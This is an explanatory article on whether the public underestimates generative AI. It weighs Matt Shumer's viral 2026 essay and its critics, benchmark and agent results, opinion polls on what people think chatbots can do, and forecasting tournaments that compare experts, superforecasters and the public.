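# Public awareness of what generative AI can do, and why people underestimate its near-term progress

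## What is the claim that the public underestimates AI, and who makes it?

Generative AI is software, trained on large amounts of data, that produces text, images, code or other content on request. It reached a mass audience in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, many people who build, study or write about these systems have come to believe that most other people do not know how much the software can already do or how fast it is improving.

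OpenAI is among those who claim that the public underestimates AI. It wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. The company admitted in the same post that its systems were "spikey" and had "serious weaknesses", as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. By September 2026 it had added a political argument. It wrote in the first of its *Research acceleration* reports (2026) that people everywhere need to understand where the most capable systems are heading, because otherwise they have no meaningful voice in how AI develops.

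The claim that the public underestimates AI combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that people misjudge what AI can do now, the second that they misjudge how fast it is improving, and the third that they misjudge how it will affect jobs, schools and the rest of society. An accountant who tests every new model may know exactly what today's models can do and still be badly wrong about next year's. An economist may predict next year's models correctly and also be right that firms will need a decade to reorganise around them. Researchers can check the first claim today by asking people what AI can do and comparing their answers with test results. Checking the second requires forecasts and time to see whether they are right. The third, which people dispute most, will take much longer to check.

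"What AI can do" has more than one meaning. Capability is what a system can do at its best, given suitable instructions and tools. For example, if a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit, a good model given the lease, the photographs and the local tenancy law may write the letter that a solicitor would have written. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it is capable of. If a hundred tenants ask for such a letter and six get one that cites a nonexistent law, the model is capable of writing a good letter but doesn't always do it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, in this case the share of tenants in such disputes who ask an AI for a letter. How people feel about AI is a separate matter, because someone can loathe the software and still judge its abilities accurately.

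### What AI could do in late 2026

Calling a public estimate too low requires something to compare it with. OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish research work inside the company without help. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated a success rate of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

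Those averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported. Some work that looks finished contains mistakes that people have to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

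*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test in physics. It consists of 50 research calculations that specialists supplied and whose answers nobody had published. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of about $2.30 per calculation. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. They ran each agent on the full set only once, so a second run could give a slightly different score.

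These calculations apply a known technique to a new case and produce an answer that someone can verify. Choosing a problem worth solving comes much earlier in research, and Chandra and colleagues found that agents lack what physicists call taste at that stage. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a person might find dull. The physicists present this as their own experience, which they could not quantify.

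In medicine, Microsoft built MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of physicians. Its benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) turns real cases into step-by-step encounters, where the system or doctor must ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. The results appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026. According to ummid.com's *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of emergency admissions, compared with 46.8%.

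The doctors worked alone, but hospitals usually send such hard cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that limitation and also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a short prompt and no panel, scored 78.9% on the hard cases. GPT-5 had been on general release since August 2025, so most of the ability that made headlines in October 2026 had been available to the public for over a year. Adoption was slower, and Microsoft was still preparing its first hospital trial, in Boston.

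### Matt Shumer's essay

The best-known statement of the claim is older than all of these results. Matt Shumer, a 26-year-old AI entrepreneur, published the essay "Something Big Is Happening" on his personal blog. Losey's response, also titled *Something Big Is Happening*, dates the essay to 9 February 2026. Shumer posted it on X the next day, and *Fortune* ran a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), the day after that.

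Shumer's post had 73 million views on X by Thursday morning, according to an interview with him preserved on QOSHE as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. A view doesn't mean that someone read all of the post's roughly 5,000 words, but few pieces of writing about AI have been viewed as widely.

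Shumer thinks that AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase as Covid was in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper looked like a crank. About three weeks later, everything had changed. He thinks that what is coming with AI is much bigger than Covid.

Shumer's evidence is how his own job has changed. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to the finished product. The AI agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, then opens the app, clicks through the buttons, tests the features and reworks whatever falls short. When Shumer tries the result, "it's usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the software and making edits. In the full essay, he also wrote that the choices made by one new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, felt like judgment and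 "Like taste", as TechRadar quoted in *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time*. According to a summary of *Something Big Is Happening*, the full essay also cites measurements by the research group METR, which showed that the length of task AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every four to seven months.

He argues that lawyers, accountants, doctors and designers are about to go through what programmers went through in the past year. The people building the systems, he says, estimate that this will happen within one to five years. He cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time.

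Shumer argues that people underestimate AI because they are judging old or weaker versions of it. Some tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and found that it made things up, which was true at the time. Most of the others use free versions, which he estimates are over a year behind the paid ones. He compares this to judging smartphones by using a flip phone. He advises people to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, select the strongest model, use it for real work for an hour a day, and put some savings aside.

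The essay makes all three claims but gives little argument connecting them. The flip phone comparison is about ability, the doubling times are about speed, and Amodei's forecast is about consequences. Shumer insists that people in technology are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened to them, and warning everyone else that they are next. However, what they report happened in programming, and the warning that other people are next is a prediction.

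Others shared his view of programming. A month earlier, Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer who follows these tools closely, had described the models of late 2025 as an inflection point, a small improvement that suddenly opened up many much harder coding problems. Matt Mullenweg, a founder of the blogging software WordPress, wrote that this was the post he had wanted to write and send to friends (ma.tt, 2026). The technology writer Om Malik needed many attempts to get through the prose, but in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (om.co, 2026) he did not dispute that coding is the early sign and that other professions will change.

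### The objections

Several of Shumer's critics began by accepting his claim about what AI can do. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, replied in *Fortune* nine days later with *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026). They agree that AI completes complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but say that is the only thing he got right, and they dispute his account of the consequences. Shumer writes that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, then explains that he builds whole apps from a few sentences, which anyone could type. Chilson and Frazier think this makes AI a great democratiser, and they worry that frightened voters will push legislators to restrict it.

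The criticism is partly right, since an essay that opens with a pandemic that killed millions is likely to scare people, whatever its author intended. But the "panicked behaviors" that the critics read into the essay are hard to find in its advice, which is to get a subscription, practice and be cautious about new debt. Their evidence for the happier view is also anecdotal, and about as weak as Shumer's example of his app. It includes a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and a journalist who saves hours on formatting newsletters.

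*A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* (Pavón) makes a different complaint, that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal. CNN reported that some experts doubted even a paid plan could do what he described, particularly because he had been vague about the model and the app (Eadicicco, *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*). Shumer told CNN that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was a test project of "medium to high complexity", but these details give little basis for judging his claim. In 2024, AI researchers accused him of exaggerating the performance of his own model. He apologised, and told CNN it was the biggest mistake of his professional life.

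The objection to anecdotes applies most strongly to claims about reliability. One finished app is enough to show that a model can build one, but "usually perfect" and "no corrections needed" are claims about frequency, which one person's account of a day's work cannot support. OpenAI's figures from October suggest that Shumer was too generous. Eight months after his essay, with newer models, the company's agents completed a little under half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. AI research is harder than building a test app, so this is only a loose comparison, but it gives no reason to stop checking the agents' work. Shumer also thought in February that he had seen a hint of taste in the models. In the autumn, the physicists behind TheoPhysEval still found it missing, and so did some of OpenAI's own researchers, Infobae reported.

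The figures also allow a rough check on the speed Shumer predicted. He wrote that if AI "kind of works" on a task today, one can be almost certain that in six months it will do it nearly perfectly. OpenAI's agents went from 23% to 46% in the seven months from March to October, which is very fast but nowhere near perfect. The hosts of the technology show TBPN had raised a more general doubt about his extrapolation, that exponential growth always runs into constraints, as it did with Covid (TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening* (2026)). That is true, but it does not help anyone work out when AI will reach those constraints.

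Shumer has a financial interest in people taking AI seriously. *Fortune* introduced him as co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite, while CNN called him a former chief executive and an investor. Tim Rice of the *Daily Wire*, quoted in Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning*, said the essay was a man who sells AI tools telling everyone that the only way out is to buy AI tools. Kumar, a programmer, went through the essay claim by claim in *Something Big Is Being Sold* and found almost no lies, but still considered it a sales pitch made of true statements without their context.

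Shumer disclosed his line of work near the top, and he recommends Claude and ChatGPT rather than his own products, although he also invites readers to follow him on X. A commercial motive is a reason to give his word less weight, especially where it is the only evidence, but it does not make any of the three claims false. The physics results do not depend on his word.

Shumer used AI to help write the essay, and some critics thought that this alone discredited it. Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* argued that if AI-generated "word salad" can persuade so many people, the critics should expect AI to be more disruptive, not less. Shumer said much the same in the interview that QOSHE reposted. But his account of how he wrote the essay weakens this argument. He gave the model articles that he admired, had it interview him, and spent over an hour answering just the first round of questions.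 The essay is therefore evidence of a fairly modest claim about what a person with firm opinions can do now with a good tool.

James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told CNN that the essay overstates the part AI plays even in software. He added that code has a logical structure and a machine can run it to see whether it works, whereas many people's jobs "are not structured in that way". This is the most important objection to extending the essay's argument from programmers to everyone else, because it challenges the claim about what AI can do in other jobs, and therefore the predicted consequences. Landay also saw little difference between free and paid versions, since companies keep moving features to the free tier. Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon University sided with Shumer on that point and called it misguided to judge AI by free services alone.

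Shumer had in effect already answered the doubt about coding. He said in the interview that AI companies trained their models on code first, so engineers see about a year early what others will get. In his invented example, a model at "level 50" in code might be at level 20 in law, and its successor at 100 and 50. The results of late 2026 fit this general idea better than they fit Landay's doubt. Nobody can run a diagnosis the way they run a program, yet MAI-DxO still beat the generalists. Inside OpenAI, agents did better at communication tasks (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar, although the tasks may not have been equally hard. Landay's point still holds for whole jobs, which combine many tasks like diagnosis or calculation with responsibility for them. The writer Haley Nahman finds the models impressive but disagrees with Shumer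 because she does not regard reading, writing and deciding as mere transactions that people will hand over once a machine can perform them (Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*).

Almost all the critics attacked the comparison with the pandemic. Pavón writes that Covid was a fast biological event that did not depend on human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. The TBPN hosts said that a surgeon, a teacher or someone who runs a petrol station would not remember February 2026 the way people remember March 2020. They were right, because no three weeks of 2026 disrupted offices and schools as the start of the pandemic did.

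But Shumer uses the comparison to make two claims, and the critics address only one of them. The first is about how suddenly life will change. The comparison fails there, and the most dramatic version of the claim about consequences fails with it. The second is that a few people can see something most have not noticed. This is a claim about what the public knows, and the speed of procurement does not refute it.

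In any case, Shumer softened his claim about timing. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes him as saying that people deserve to know and prepare even if there is only a 20% chance of this happening. That is a sound reason to issue a warning, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in his essay, where he wrote that he knew the next two to five years would be disorienting. He did not offer 20% as his own forecast, but if it were correct, a public that expected no great upheaval would probably be right.

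Slow institutions affect only the consequences of AI, by delaying its adoption, and on this point Shumer and his critics are closer than either side makes it sound. In the *Fortune* version of his essay, Shumer already concedes that the effects will take time to spread through the economy, and that compliance, liability and inertia will hold some industries back. In the interview he allowed that AI might still not affect people a year from now. On TBPN he said that AI can draft and review legal documents like a junior associate but won't argue cases in court for years, so partners may thrive while beginners struggle (TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M view AI essay* (2026)). He wrote the essay for his parents. His father, a lawyer a few years from retirement, hopes to retire before AI disrupts his work, and by Shumer's own reckoning he has a fair chance.

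## What do people believe AI is and can do?

Shumer thought that people underestimate AI because most have tried only old or free versions. People may also misunderstand what kind of machine it is. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked a nationally representative sample of 2,301 US adults how chatbots work. Searchlight wrote mainly about attitudes but published the full data, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) goes through the answers question by question.

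### How people think a chatbot works

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 28% correctly answered that chatbots produce replies by guessing what words should come next, using patterns they have learned. Another 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. When asked how AI learns to write, a third said that programmers had written down the rules.

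The two popular beliefs, that AI looks up answers in a database and that it follows a script, both give people a reason to expect little from it on a new task. A database contains only the answers that somebody put there. Someone who thinks a chatbot uses one will expect it to know the capital of Mongolia, but not to compare three roofers' quotes for her house, because nobody has stored an answer about her roof. A script is even more limited, since it covers only the questions its writers foresaw, like a bank's telephone menu. Both beliefs also make progress look slow, because people would have to add every new entry or line. People who think this way wouldn't expect an AI to solve physics problems whose answers had never appeared in print.

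Believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can also make people trust those answers too much. Mishra worries that someone who thinks a chatbot retrieves verified facts will see little reason to check them. The belief therefore makes AI seem less capable and more reliable than it is. For example, a tenant who believes this may never think to ask a chatbot for a letter about his own deposit. If he does ask, he may not check whether the law cited in the letter exists.

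Searchlight didn't ask people what they would expect from a new task, so this link is an inference. Some respondents probably didn't know and picked the option that sounded most like Google. The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web or a company's files before they reply.

Mishra also concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, since only 51% knew what "hallucination" means. But people can know that AI makes things up without knowing the term. Many of the others took the word literally (21% thought the AI creates images in its mind) or guessed that too many questions had overwhelmed the system (18%). *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes a May 2025 survey that avoided the term, in which 70% of a representative sample of 1,503 Americans said that generative AI makes mistakes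 at least sometimes.

### Errors that lower expectations and errors that raise them

*Six misconceptions about large language models*, by the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), lists six common errors about the models behind chatbots, including the belief that they are giant lookup tables. In each case, people take something true and treat it as an account of the whole system. Lin sorts the errors by the technical distinction that people blur, but one can also sort them by what they lead people to expect.

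| Misconception | What is true in it | Effect on expectations |
|---|---|---|
| The model is just autocomplete | Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text | Lowers them |
| Its output is the average of the internet | It learns from a huge amount of text, and common settings favour bland answers | Lowers them |
| It only memorises its training text | It sometimes repeats passages word for word | Lowers them |
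| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model doesn't change during a chat, but the product may save information and reuse it | "Everything" raises them, "nothing" lowers them |
| Its later training is just a removable safety filter | Companies do add some separate filters | Little effect on expected ability, but makes changing its behaviour look easy |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | "Like a human" raises them, "nothing" lowers them |

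More of the beliefs on the list underestimate AI than overestimate it, but Lin did not count how many people hold each one. Searchlight's 45% is a rough estimate for only one of them.

Explaining how the technology works may not correct the public's expectations, because the autocomplete error is very close to the answer that Searchlight counted as correct. Someone can know that a chatbot predicts words, conclude that it can only finish sentences, and underestimate it as badly as someone who thinks it looks up answers in a database. Lin argues that prediction describes each step, not what the whole system can achieve. A product can turn the model's words into commands, run them, feed back the results and let the model continue. GeneGPT, which connects an older OpenAI model to public genetics databases in this way, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without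 such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The "average of the internet" theory also does not easily explain the performance of PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers. It answered questions about the literature with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who could use the whole internet and had up to a week for each set of questions. Lin blames bland writing mostly on the settings and instructions that companies choose for their products.

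People make the opposite mistake when they take a fluent, friendly reply as a sign of a mind with stable beliefs and goals. After one impressive answer, they may then expect the system to be as consistently competent as a good colleague. Lin thinks that current models have no human-like understanding, and would instead ask which tasks a given system can do reliably. That question is useful whether or not Lin is right about understanding.

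### What people think AI can do today

Pollsters seldom ask the public what AI can do. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults 17 questions on topics such as the tools they use, their anxieties and regulation, but none about what AI can do. The CBS News *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* covers particular tasks, but asks whether people would be comfortable handing them over. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also named tasks, but asked about a decade from now. An earlier quiz from Pew Research Center (2023) tested whether people recognise AI in everyday products such as spam filters, and 30% got all six questions right. These results show how well people know where companies use AI, but little about how capable they think it is.

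The most direct recent poll, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, asked 1,110 US adult citizens in July 2026 whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. On questions that need complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better than humans and 28% worse. Respondents rated AI highest on factual knowledge (44% better, 18% worse) and lowest on creativity (25% better, 37% worse). People who use AI a lot rated it more highly on all three.

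A majority thought AI was at least as good as the average person, which contradicts the simple claim that most people have no idea how good AI is. A large minority gave low estimates, and by July 2026 some of those were clearly out of date. GPT-5, by then almost a year old, was better than generalist doctors at diagnosing hard cases. But "complex reasoning" also includes planning a house move or working out why a business is losing customers, and no single test covers all of these tasks.

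The word "think" also makes the answers hard to interpret. The share who said AI thinks better than a toddler was 45 points higher than the share who said worse, so over a quarter of respondents did not say "better". Some of them may have a very low opinion of AI, while others may believe that software doesn't think at all. When YouGov asked about named politicians, the answers also depended on what people thought of the politicians. Respondents rated AI above Donald Trump by 52% to 19%, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to do so.

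People rate AI lower when asked about practical tasks. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. The tasks include driving a car, giving medical or financial advice and making hiring recommendations. Over those three years, the share who thought AI worse fell by only seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and most of that change went to "about the same" rather than "better". In the same research, 70% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, though only 28% could tell Searchlight how a chatbot answers.

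Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning in written cases than doctors using conventional resources. About two years later, Gallup found that the public still rated AI below people for medical advice. However, doctors who used GPT-4 in the trial scored only two points higher than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who prefer a doctor's advice may be right about the whole job and still not know how good the models are at diagnostic reasoning, one of its hardest parts.

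People may know more about their own work. In July and August 2025, Verasight's *Many Americans in the labor force say AI could do some of* (2025) asked 971 people in the US labour force how much of their job AI could do. Half said not much (27%) or none (23%), 37% said some, 10% said most and 3% said all. We can't judge how accurate these answers are without knowing each person's job, since "none" is accurate for a roofer but probably not for a translator.

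Even when a survey question has a correct answer, that answer can go out of date. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked Americans what current models were good at. Many thought the models were strong at maths and memory but weak at common sense and sounding sympathetic, which Dupont and colleagues called almost the opposite of the truth. That criticism was fair about maths in May 2024 but not by late 2026, so people who had never changed their minds about maths had become right. An older true-or-false quiz from the Allen Institute for AI, taken by 1,547 US adults, is even more out of date. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, only 16% passed, and 79% lost a mark for believing that AI can write basic software by itself, which it can now do easily.

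The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose newsletter covered the quiz, wasn't sure of all the answers. He had worked on a system that read chest X-rays about as well as radiologists, but he knew that such systems often do worse outside the laboratory, so he leaned towards "don't know". People answering a true-or-false question about what AI "can" do have to guess whether "can" refers to capability or reliability.

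Direct evidence from other countries is even thinner. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 about use, trust and attitudes. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of what chatbots told them about topics such as health, law and elections. These figures measure beliefs about reliability, and are probably a little high for the country as a whole, since respondents came from an online panel and 59% had a degree. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked about an ability, creativity. Of the 212 members of the public surveyed, 74% strongly believed AI incapable of it, compared with 32% of people who research or build AI. But the public respondents, mostly Europeans, came from mailing lists, social media and similar places, so they don't represent any country. Some may also have meant that creativity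 requires intention, even if AI can write a good poem.

Pollsters have rarely tested the claim that the public underestimates today's AI. Answers to the few direct questions suggest that many Americans do underestimate AI, particularly on expert tasks, but they don't show that most do.

### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) seems to offer better evidence, because it sets the public's answers beside those of specialists. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences in the previous year or so, and their fields included business and ethics as well as engineering, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*

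Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. And 74% of experts, but again only 17% of the public, thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive. These are forecasts of AI's effects rather than judgments of what the models can do, though the productivity question comes closest to measuring beliefs about ability. Anyone who expected AI to do hours of skilled work would probably also expect it to raise productivity, unless they thought that people would become lazier or spend the time correcting its mistakes.

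Other answers point the opposite way. The public was much more likely than the experts to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64% to 39%), and AI would have to do much of workers' work to replace them. More experts than members of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers (62% to 33%) and lawyers (38% to 23%), but more of the public expected it to reduce the number of teachers (43% to 31%). About 40% of the public thought it likely that AI would think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. These answers are too mixed to conclude that the public simply underrates AI.

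The experts' answers can't be assumed correct either. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive, so the experts' average depends partly on the ratio of men to women at AI conferences. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers tend to blame the public's distrust on ignorance. In her institute's surveys, people's views were nuanced and did not rely on technical knowledge. Enock and Margetts also found nuanced views in Britain, where 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. Neither feeling shows how capable a person thinks the systems are.

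### Too fast, and still underrated

Polls about the pace of AI are even easier to misread. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research group NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said the same, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed in another poll three weeks later. Almost two-thirds of Australians thought so too, according to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), though the group campaigns for regulation.

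These numbers don't show that the public has noticed how fast AI is improving. Respondents who say AI is moving "too quickly" mean that it is moving faster than they would like, and they can say so without estimating either speed. A father who thinks that chatbots copy essays out of a database can still object to how fast they are arriving in his daughter's school. Some people may even want AI to slow down because they underrate it. A patient who believes that AI gives poor medical advice has good reason to answer "too quickly" when she hears that her hospital is about to install it.

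People also have different kinds of AI in mind when they answer. Pew asked the same respondents what type of AI they think of first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents. Pew began the fieldwork a week after Shumer posted his essay. The answers give some support to OpenAI's complaint that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots, though people may know of types they didn't mention.

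A better question is whether AI has moved faster than people expected, because anyone who says yes is admitting they once expected too little. In the May 2026 YouGov poll, 51% said yes, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*. When Dupont and colleagues asked Americans much the same question two years earlier, 51% also said yes.

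## Do people expect slower progress than actually happens?

People who say AI has moved faster than they expected may misremember what they expected, and many had probably never thought about it. Forecasts written down in advance are better evidence because researchers can compare them with what happened.

### Forecasts from 2022

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts for those questions in *Assessing Near-Term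 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Four of those questions were about tests of AI. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems actually reached.

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
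| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold-medal score, which AI reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives ten unrelated things a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen, so one such event doesn't show that her forecast was wrong. Here all four results occurred, although the superforecasters had given them an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would have put the chance of all four occurring at about 1 in 32,000. But a better model tends to score higher on every test, so this was closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

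The superforecasters were cautious about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off, forecasting $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Perhaps specialists tend to be hopeful about their own field, and AI happened to be a field where that hope was justified.

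Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions favored this rule, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores before. In 2019 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the prediction site Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyses the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications.

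None of these forecasters were ordinary members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared its tournament participants with a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of the field and the 3rd percentile. However, the score covers all 38 questions and measures how far off people were but not in which direction, so it doesn't show that the public expected too little from AI.

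### Where the public expects less than experts

A newer project by the same institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), compares the public with experts directly. It has surveyed the same groups of people about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's members and its first three surveys, or waves. The panel has 339 experts (119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, which gives members a reason to report what they expect rather than what they hope for.

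The institute drew most of the public group from people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, whom it had found through an online research platform. It invited about 2,600 of them, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school. Finally, it gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. After this, the sample matched the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party.

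Reweighting can't make the sample typical in every way. For example, a 60-year-old Republican plumber who spends half an hour forecasting AI has to represent others of the same age, party and occupation who would never do so. LEAP also gives participants background information and, where possible, past figures before they answer. The results are therefore forecasts by fairly diligent people who have just read a briefing. Most Americans could give quite different answers without one.

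Even with the briefing, the public expected less than the experts did on most questions. The table shows some of the larger differences, from Murphy and colleagues and from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Forecast | Experts | Public | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a maths PhD student days | 75% | 50% | Capability |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% | Diffusion |
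| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that mention AI methods or terms in their abstracts, 2030 | About 30% | About 21% | Diffusion |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% | Consequences |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040 | 32% | 22% | Consequences |

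Only the FrontierMath forecast is directly about what AI can do. A person could give a low figure for work hours because she thinks the models are weak, or because her office is slow to adopt new technology. The groups also agreed on some questions, including how much electricity AI will use and what share of new drug sales it will account for by 2030.

Experts' and the public's forecasts overlap a great deal. In Murphy and colleagues' results, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public roughly 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The public also expects AI to advance. LEAP told participants that people were using generative AI in 2% of work hours, so a forecast of 10% meant a fivefold rise in about five years.

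Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

### The flaw in the scenario question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and no human freelance programmer can outperform it. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its own panelists would choose each scenario when asked in 2030, and the average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this figure, one of LEAP's best-publicised, as the chance that the average expert gave the scenario of happening.

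The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the difference between the chance of rapid progress and the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" on the Effective Altruism Forum, after another user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. She should then expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel expected a share of 23%, he would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

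Few respondents probably did this sum. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. The 23% probably combines answers to different interpretations of the question, and nobody can now separate them.

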